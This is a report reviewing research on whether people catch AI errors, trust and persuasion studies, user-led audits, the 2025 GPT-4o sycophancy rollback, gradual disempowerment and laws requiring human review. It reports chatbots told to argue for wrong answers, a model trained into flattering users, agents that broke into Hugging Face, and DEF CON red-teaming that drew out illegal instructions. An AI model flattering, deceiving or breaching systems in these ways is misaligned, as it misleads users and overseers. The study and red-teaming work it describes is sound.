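At a 20% checking rate, one report arrives each day. If people lose the habit and the rate falls to 2%, one arrives every ten days. These rates are illustrative, but they multiply, so a tenfold change at any step has the same effect. Getting users to report 10% of the errors they recognise, perhaps with a simpler form, would offset the drop in checking.

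Users will also report answers that were right. If they check 20% of the 999,000 correct answers, mistake 1% of the ones they check for errors and report 1% of these supposed errors, the developer will receive about 20 false alarms a day along with the one genuine report. Users who doubt everything send more of both, so the developer gains most from users who can tell good answers from bad.

A single report may not be enough to fix a fault either. If the 1,000 errors come from 100 equally common faults, the developer hears about each one roughly once every 100 days and may never see a pattern. But if one fault causes most of the errors, it will stand out within a week.

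### Trusting a chatbot that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the recognition step. More than 900 people answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. For one question, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

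The adviser was usually a chatbot, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth conversation the chatbot always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it won the participant over in that last conversation:

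| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Last question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One they were confidently right about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | One they were confidently right about | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One they were confidently right or wrong about | 90% | 55% | – |

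When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful chatbot much more than on the unhelpful one. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. In the third experiment, the unhelpful chatbot did slightly better than the helpful one (48% against 38%), though this could easily be chance. This fits the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people lost confidence in a model after the researchers had shown them its errors, but outside the laboratory there is often nobody to point the errors out.

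The third experiment's result is also worrying. After giving four correct answers, the chatbot argued for a wrong one against people who had been right and were on average 95% confident, and it persuaded 67% of them to abandon their correct answer. Relying on an adviser with a good record is usually sensible, but it makes the adviser's rare errors harder to catch.

Participants noticed some of the false claims. In the third experiment, those who got no feedback sided with the chatbot in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had rejected some of its false claims were no more resistant to it in the last conversation. They seem to have treated each error as a single bad answer rather than as a sign that the chatbot was unreliable. Users who do the same will have little reason to report an error.

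Even people who knew the chatbot was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the unhelpful chatbot thought it was about equally likely that the chatbot had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. If an AI system were deceiving its users, many of them might report it as an ordinary error, or not report it at all.

In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser instead of an AI. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They weren't told which kind of adviser they had. Most of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly, while those who talked to a human were about evenly split. The human advisers were about as persuasive whether or not participants took them for an AI. The AI's messages were roughly four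 times as long as the humans' and used much more mathematics, so its advantage probably came from its arguments and not from a belief that machines are more reliable. In the third experiment, a chatbot that only stated an answer persuaded participants 17% of the time, compared with 42% for one that argued its case.

People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that willingness to work through an argument protects people more than confidence in their own knowledge does. Even among the answers that participants had given with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had chosen difficult questions.

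The experiments probably understate how well people can check AI in ordinary life. Participants could not look anything up and had no money at stake, and most were students at one American university. The chatbots were also trying to persuade them, whereas a chatbot that is wrong by accident may drop the claim when a user objects. But participants were told that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, which is more warning than many users get. Jones and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that doubt is a weak defence when people have only the conversation to go on.

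### How often people check

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* measures how people behave in conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It sampled nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. About 12% of them produced an "artifact", a finished product such as a document or a program. In those conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to explain their goal, but less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

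Axios' *Finish Line* (2026) takes this to mean that users question output less the more polished it is. That may be so, but users could instead be checking it outside the conversation, by running a program or later comparing a report with their own files. The differences are also only a few points. Even so, they are a bad sign for the detection network, because Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks. If people ask for finished products when a task is complex, they check least where errors are most likely.

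### Faults that users found

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied how ordinary users find and investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, whose face the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's software, which automatically cropped large pictures to fit the page, showed only Madland. Other users began to test the software, some by posting tall pictures with Barack Obama's face at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, then swapping the two. The software seemed to favour McConnell either way.

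Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but its tests missed the problem because people used the software in ways its team had not foreseen. Shen and colleagues describe a similar failure by a company that had spent many months removing gender and racial biases from an image-captioning program. The team did not learn until after release that the program had a wide range of other faults, such as calling mosques and synagogues "churches".

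In such cases the users' advantage was their variety. There may be no one on a development team who would think to test a captioning program on a synagogue, but among a million users many will post a picture of one and know at once that the caption is wrong. They don't need to distrust AI to notice such errors. Madland was complaining about another company's software when he came across the fault in Twitter's.

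Users also tested one another's claims on Twitter, where some posted evidence for a suspected pattern and others posted evidence against it. This can filter out false alarms before they reach the developer. People who avoid a system can't run such tests.

Users need more than evidence to get a response from companies and governments. For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 17,984 tweets about four such cases. Some tweets offered explanations or evidence, but many only passed on the news or expressed anger. Li and colleagues concluded that tweets spreading news or anger were especially important in getting companies and governments to act. At least three of the four cases led to some change. Twitter apologised within weeks of Madland's post and removed the cropping software eight months after it, in May 2021.

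Three out of four is probably much better than usual, since Li and colleagues picked cases that had attracted a lot of attention. They also mention a group of video makers who suspected YouTube of cutting off advertising income from LGBTQ content and went public only after the company didn't answer them. Complaints that never spread are hard for researchers to count because they leave few traces.

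Public disapproval of AI could help at this last step. If many people already distrust AI companies, a complaint may spread faster and journalists may take it up sooner. That would give companies more reason to respond, even if the distrust didn't help anyone find the fault.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The updated model praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

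OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had clearly identified the problem through monitoring that included user feedback. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This was much faster than Twitter's eight months, and it is one of the best examples of use revealing a problem that tests had missed.

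But users had also helped cause the fault and get it past OpenAI's checks. During training, the company had rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. It now thinks this weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Before the full release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results with users.

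The expert testers were therefore the first to suspect a problem, though they had not identified it as sycophancy. Public complaints exposed what the trial had missed, perhaps because people could describe what was wrong instead of only rating an answer. When a fault pleases people, the detection chain fails at the first step, since someone who has just read that her business plan is brilliant has little wish to check. Flattery may also make her easier to mislead. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that chatbots that flattered participants were more likely to persuade them, but they had not assigned flattery at random, so they could not show that it was the cause.

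OpenAI promised to give more weight to its testers' judgment and to block future releases over faults like this one, even if trials with users went well. Those changes rely on a few trained people being sceptical at the right moment, and on managers listening to them.

### Recruiting people to look

Developers and researchers can also organise searches for errors instead of hoping that the public will notice them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding further biases in its cropping software. OpenAI has run a public contest for reports of bad output. At an event at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others, and got some of the chatbots to give instructions for illegal acts.

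A modest effort of this kind can produce as many error reports as a large number of casual users. In the earlier example, the public sent in one genuine report a day. If 2,000 recruits each checked 50 random answers from the same chatbot, they would see about 100 errors between them. If they recognised and reported half, the developer would get 50 reports, as many as the public would send in 50 days. Testers usually look where they expect errors rather than at random, so they should find more.

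*WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that guides users through testing image generators and passes their findings to people who work on AI in industry. According to Park and colleagues, users who tried it over several weeks found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and the industry staff thought the reports were good enough to act on. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed going further by copying software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws. They recommended a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to share each report with other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

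AI can help people look for faults, but it can also make them less careful. Park and colleagues had 71 people test an AI shopping assistant with and without help from other AI systems, which suggested lines of attack, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The testers' attacks succeeded 14.2% of the time with that help and 4.0% without it. But the testers often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change, even though their only task was to find faults. Four industry specialists who reviewed the results wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether an attack would still work after a repair, and they wanted someone to evaluate the AI helpers.

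### What users cannot see

Users are worst at finding plausible errors. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, and a false answer on an unfamiliar subject looks much like a true one. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) reports that even professionals can miss such errors. One of the paper's development teams saw clinicians trust a medical model's predictions unconditionally in cases where the developers knew that some were wrong. The paper also cites a German court that in 2026 held Google liable for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users knew not to trust such information blindly, finding that nothing had warned readers that the content might be unreliable.

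Some faults are invisible in any single answer. If a hiring program rejects slightly too many older applicants, each of them receives an ordinary rejection and can't compare it with the others. Apple's credit card, one of the cases studied by Li and colleagues, was an exception. It often gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives, and couples could discover this by comparing their cards.

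The employer who uses the hiring program never meets the people it wrongly rejects and may be happy with it. Harm to third parties often goes unreported for this reason. When misuse is deliberate, the user wants the harm. Someone who gets a chatbot to help him write malicious software has found a serious fault in its safeguards, but he is very unlikely to report it.

The public can't find faults in systems that a developer uses only internally, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the models that help to build their successors. Only the developer's staff, its automated monitors and any outside evaluators it admits can check these systems.

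## Does keeping people in human roles guard against gradual disempowerment?

Keeping people in their jobs protects human influence only if they still make real decisions and their institution would struggle without them. Public resistance to automation keeps some jobs human, but it is strongest for therapists, childcare workers and clergy, and much weaker for the clerks and planners who do much of the daily work of governments and companies. Recent laws that require a human decision often require only that someone check what the AI recommends, and an employer can make that check thorough or nearly meaningless.

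### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever rebelled. They observe that these institutions serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees it. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour and thought. They think this need may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI does the work instead, institutions have less reason to serve people. People also find it harder to steer them, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves little. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

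In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, less income would reach households, and companies would have less reason to supply them. Wages might not show this until late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in that model would have little reason to resist while they still had the power to.

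Culture has depended on people to pass on beliefs and customs, so those that ruined their followers' communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and discuss material among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies with today's "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and need their citizens' consent less. The comparison has some merit, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Politicians also seek the votes of pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Elections can therefore survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens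 economically, but no country has tested whether they would survive if that dependence almost disappeared.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another, because companies enriched by automation can use their money to lobby for laws that allow more of it. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households can buy what they need again, but they then depend for their income on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

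### What a human in the job can still do

Resistance to automation could interrupt this process by keeping institutions dependent on people, which would leave workers some bargaining power. A strike stops all work at a tax office run entirely by people, but if AI does 90% of the work, a strike stops only the remaining tenth, unless the rest depends on that tenth.

People in these jobs can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply the law with some discretion, and that soldiers and police officers can decline to carry out a command. Suppose a government gives an unlawful order, and each person needed to carry it out has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

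1 − 0.99^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99% with 500 people and about 5% with five. Real colleagues influence one another, though, and a single refusal may not stop anything. Staff have also carried out terrible orders throughout history. But a government that needs many people's help has more possible refusals to worry about than one that needs only a few.

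Finally, people who still do a job have the skills to take it back from a machine. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace. If an office trains nobody new and loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year, fewer than half remain after seven years.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out this sort of resistance. Real societies, he argues, debate new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. He also thinks major social conflict could begin before advanced AI arrives, because people will react to its expected arrival. The votes against data centres in November 2026 fit his account.

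Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker one to think that people would resist it successfully. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they think it would be hard because companies that profit from automation could influence both policy and public opinion. Both views imply that resistance is more likely to work early, when people have the most leverage because institutions still need them.

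### Which jobs people want kept human

The broadest evidence on this comes from a study by Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate jobs from a list of 940. Participants rated each job twice, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining an AI that did the job better than a person and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the jobs with today's AI and 58% with the better, cheaper one.

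Most resistance was about performance, and Friis and Riley expect it to fade as AI improves. According to their abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), people consider 12% of jobs morally off-limits to AI, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. People objected to AI in these jobs on grounds such as dignity, however well it performed. Better performance did win people over for jobs such as clerk, data entry keyer and transport planner.

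If the 12% of jobs that the public ruled out automating as immoral all fall among the 42% without support for automation, the public neither supported automating the other 30% nor ruled it out as immoral. Support for keeping those jobs human may depend on what people see AI do. Even the moral objections might weaken, because participants were only imagining a superior AI. A parent who rejects an AI childminder in a survey may change her mind after her neighbours have used one for five years.

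In a smaller study, *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people for their views on AI in five jobs, and their reasons. The jobs included lawyer, elementary school teacher and the government interviewer who decides who qualifies for benefits. Another 97 people judged AI for personal uses such as medical advice and meal planning. People accepted the personal uses more readily and disagreed more about the jobs. They appealed to a rule, such as that the work needs human empathy, more often when rejecting a use than when accepting one. They were also less accepting of AI in jobs that require more education. People may therefore be quicker to oppose replacing a lawyer with AI than a benefits interviewer, who needs only a high school diploma, although the interviewer's decisions may matter more to a poor family.

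People who object morally to AI seem to use it less. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues in which people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition to AI used it 42% less. The researchers measured this opposition up to 573 days before the behaviour. They also found that people who objected morally to AI in one area, such as art, tended to object in others, such as legal tools and companionship. This seems to conflict with Friis and Riley's finding that people consider only a narrow set of jobs off-limits to AI. The two results could both be right if a minority objects to AI nearly everywhere while most people object only in a few jobs.

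*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations and found that they favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about job loss and reduced enjoyment. People can therefore keep their job titles while AI takes over their work task by task. This does little harm if the tasks are scheduling and filing, but much more if they include gathering the facts on which a decision depends.

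### Laws that require a human

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a term the law does not define, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

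National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reviews timecards and flags an employee as often absent. A human reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag to fire her. The reviewer catches the mistake by looking beyond the timecards, but the law lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used, and the timecards alone would have confirmed the absences. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation.

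The law is narrow in other ways. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The new law's civil penalty is $500 per violation (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If a careful review takes a manager ten hours at $60 an hour, it costs $600, more than the penalty, though courts can also order other relief.

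An employer that obeys this law can still replace its staff with AI. Another new California law, SB 951, requires an employer that makes mass layoffs because of automation to disclose which jobs it is cutting and what technology will do the work, but it does not forbid the layoffs. The state will publish summaries of these notices, which should help measure the loss of human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues call for.

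Illinois reserved more of the work itself for humans. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, a licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. The AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make independent decisions about therapy. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

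The ban on AI conversations does more to preserve the therapist's judgment than the approval rule alone would. Because she has to talk to the client herself, she can check the AI's plan against her own knowledge of the client. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so people can still seek some kinds of help from AI.

California has passed similar rules for other professions. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Lawyers may not hand core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). How much these rules protect human judgment will depend on what counts as replacing it.

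### A benefits officer with and without power

Consider a government office where an AI system assesses disability claims. Each week it recommends refusing 200 claims, and 40 of those recommendations are wrong. The office could keep humans in charge in either of two ways (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Real control | Nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who review refusals | Ten | One |
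| Time for each refusal | Almost two hours | About 11 minutes |
| Information | The full file and a call to the claimant | A score and a one-line reason |
| If an officer overrules the system | She records her reasons | Her manager counts it against her |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| People wrongly refused each week | 10 | 36 |

Either office would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every refusal. But the officer in the nominal one has little chance to disagree and may take the blame when the system is wrong. Even reviewers with more time can defer too much, as the testers in Park and colleagues' study often did when an AI suggested verdicts.

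Now suppose a minister who wants to save money has the system refuse anyone who has missed an appointment, which the law does not allow. Ten officers who read the files and talk to claimants would soon notice the system refusing valid claims over missed appointments. They could approve those claims anyway, complain to their union or give evidence in court. The officer with 11 minutes might notice that refusals had gone up, but she would have little evidence of why. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar weakness, because the government had largely removed the checks that staff used to make before it demanded money.

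An agency could test which kind of control it has by slipping recommendations it knows to be wrong into an officer's queue and counting how many she reverses. The ordinary reversal rate would be less informative, since a low rate could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking. The agency could also have officers decide a random 5% of claims before they see the system's recommendation, which would keep their skills in use and show how often they and the system disagree.

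Real control is expensive. If an officer costs $1,500 a week, the nine extra officers cost $13,500 a week and prevent 26 wrongful refusals, at about $520 each. That is small compared with what a disabled person loses when an office wrongly refuses her claim. But if the system improves until only four of its 200 refusals are wrong, and officers catch the same proportions as before, the extra staff prevent 2.6 wrongful refusals a week, at about $5,200 each. Cutting those staff would save as much money as before but lead to fewer wrongful refusals, so a finance ministry will find the cuts easier to defend each year. That calculation leaves out the officers' ability to resist an unlawful order, which is worth as much as before.

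### Who can afford to keep people

Companies must make the same calculation about their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that keeps strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that let AI decide, and may go out of business. Competition could therefore eliminate the most careful companies first.

A law that binds every competitor can reduce the competitive penalty for keeping people in their roles. An Illinois therapy practice does not lose clients to a local rival that uses AI therapists, because the law bans the rival from using them too. A benefits office has no competitors, so the pressure on it comes only from its budget. The argument about competition is much stronger for an investment bank or a software company, whose rivals may be in countries with no such law. Among governments, it is strongest in defence. California's law on firing makes an exception for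 some aircraft, space and military work where federal law or a federal contract reasonably requires an automated system.

Part of the penalty for employing people comes from policy, because employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules, while few comparable taxes or rules apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and using some of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They also warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. And if only some countries keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for a better solution.

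A stopgap may still be worthwhile, since a safety margin only has to provide time. But it would have to last until researchers and governments had worked out how people could keep their influence once their labour was no longer needed. Very few of the laws passed so far address that problem.

### Whose jobs the rules protect

Rules that keep people in jobs also protect the incomes of those who already have them. Illinois's licensing department, IDFPR, said in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the law would protect patients and the jobs of thousands of providers. In another IDFPR statement (2025), a lobbyist for the state's social workers called the law a win for "professional integrity." Someone who cannot afford a human therapist gains little from a rule that protects therapists, and may lose a cheaper alternative.

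Friis and Riley found that the jobs where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers. They conclude that this resistance could widen economic and racial inequality while reducing gender inequality somewhat. Such resistance would be a poor guard against disempowerment because it would leave influence with people who already have more than most.

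Defenders of these rules can reply that a safeguard lasts longer when someone has a selfish reason to maintain it. Unions will still care about automated firing even if voters lose interest, and California's labour federation backed the new law. Managers may also resist because, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute observes, AI can threaten the authority of the people companies expect to approve it.

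But workers' interests differ from the public's. California's law does not cover workers whose union contract explicitly waives it and meets certain other conditions. A union could therefore give up human review of firings in exchange for higher pay, which might benefit its members but would still remove a human decision. Likewise, a benefits officers' union might accept an AI system in return for a promise of no redundancies, although the officers' judgment matters more to claimants than the officers' job security does.

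### Protected carers and automated offices

Moral resistance to AI is strongest in care, therapy and religion, but much of the influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues is in finance, administration and security. A society could have only human priests and childminders and still let AI decide who gets a loan, which companies receive investment and whom the police watch.

Those protected jobs matter for culture because childcare workers and clergy pass on values. If they stay human, people keep one of their ways of shaping what the next generation believes. But AI also reaches people through their own phones, and a parent who insists on a human childminder may still ask a chatbot how to raise her child. People in the study by Mun and colleagues accepted AI more readily for personal use than in professional roles.

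People don't accept AI in every office job either. The meta-analysis of consumer studies found more aversion to AI in law and welfare than in management. Friis and Riley found that people objected to AI fraud examiners even though AI can do much of the work. Office workers also have a personal reason to resist AI. In the *What is Work For?* (2026) survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

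These workers understand the institutions where Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence, and many of them are still hard to replace. But workers who fear losing their jobs mainly have a reason to defend their posts and salaries, and an employer can meet that demand by keeping the staff and moving their decisions to AI. To protect claimants as well, benefits officers would have to bargain over how they work. They could ask, for instance, for a weekly limit on how many refusals each officer reviews and a guarantee that nobody loses pay for overruling the system.

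## What check is lost if people come to trust AI readily?

If people trusted AI readily, they would question fewer of its mistakes. Laws that require human oversight would make up for only part of the loss, because even trained professionals miss many errors in AI output in experiments. Political opposition to AI could outlast everyday wariness, because it depends less on doubts about AI's answers than on disapproval of its effects, and that disapproval has been rising.

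### What wears aversion down

By the early 2020s, people's average aversion to AI's judgment had already become small, and experience with AI may reduce it further. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economics experiments, describes a forecasting study in which people became less averse to an algorithm as they learned how its results compared with the alternative. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), frequent users of AI trusted it more, but people who knew more about AI trusted its competence less. Use and knowledge may therefore have opposite effects on trust.

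Better performance is a good reason to trust AI, but people also respond to cues unrelated to performance. Irlenbusch cites a field experiment at a truck-sharing platform, where drivers' response rate fell by 11% when they learned at the start of a call that the voice was a chatbot's. Adding hesitation sounds such as "um" offset some of the loss, although these sounds are no evidence that the job on offer is a good one. Fluent text may have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured language makes doctors defer more, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

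In another experiment described by Irlenbusch, people under time pressure became less confident in their own forecasts and relied more on an algorithm. An employer who gives staff more cases because AI has sped up the work might therefore also make them less inclined to question the AI's output. Default settings that leave out the human alternative can have a similar effect.

### AI against champion debaters

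AI can also change people's opinions through argument, possibly including their opinions of AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

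Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points and AI by about 12.9. The debaters did not improve significantly when coached with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages about as short and slow as a debater's. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, compared with 54 words in 95 seconds for debaters, so it could make many more factual claims. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

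In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore changes little in the long run, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. This matters because many people use a chatbot every day.

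These experiments measured opinions on policy and donations, not trust in AI. The researchers also did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, so distrust of AI had little chance to protect them, though it may help people who do know. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. If that distrust fades, AI will become more useful to anyone who wants to change people's minds, including companies that want the public to trust their products.

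### Second opinions and the skill to give them

Someone who trusts an AI's answer has less reason to ask anybody else. Relying on the AI can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a case correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right in about 97% of cases. If all three instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 95% of the time, each doctor improves, but the majority is right only 95% of the time because all three make the same mistakes. Irlenbusch cites an experiment in which working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgments less diverse, which made the crowd less accurate.

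A second opinion is also worth little if the person giving it cannot recognise a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

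| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the correct rating, though even they were wrong more often than right. A hospital with a very accurate system would rarely see the benefit of that experience and might spend less on training. The suggestions in this experiment were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results can't be used to predict how many errors radiologists would make in practice.

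The claim that using AI erodes people's skills is less certain. Irlenbusch cites a study in which an AI tutor raised students' test scores by 0.23 standard deviations without reducing how much they read on their own. In another, grades rose in university courses where AI could help with the work, but the results raised concerns about gaps in students' knowledge. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use AI as an answer engine may get worse at forming their own hypotheses, though it relies partly on opinion papers and surveys. If skills fade, the effect could reinforce itself, because people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

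### When few people ask for a human

Customers who dislike AI give companies a reason to keep employing people. In a study cited by Irlenbusch, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music when they did not know its source, but once they knew AI had made it, they liked it much less and would pay much less for it. If listeners stopped minding, record companies would have less reason to hire musicians.

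If most people came to trust AI, those who still wanted a human would find it harder to get one. Suppose a telephone advice service of any size costs a bank at least $1 million a year for supervision, training and premises. That is at least $10 per customer if 100,000 people use it, but at least $200 if only 5,000 do, and at that point the bank will probably close the service or charge for it. Closing it would deprive those 5,000 customers of their alternative to AI and the bank of staff who could take over if its AI failed.

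But lower demand for human judgment is not always a loss. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment in technology recruitment in which telling applicants that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Some of these women may have trusted AI mainly because they expected human recruiters to be biased. If they were right, keeping the option of a human recruiter would help them little.

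### The political price of restricting AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later decided that it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. He considers a plan in which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check one another's compliance. He lists 15 developments that could make this plan costly or impossible, including untracked chips and the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

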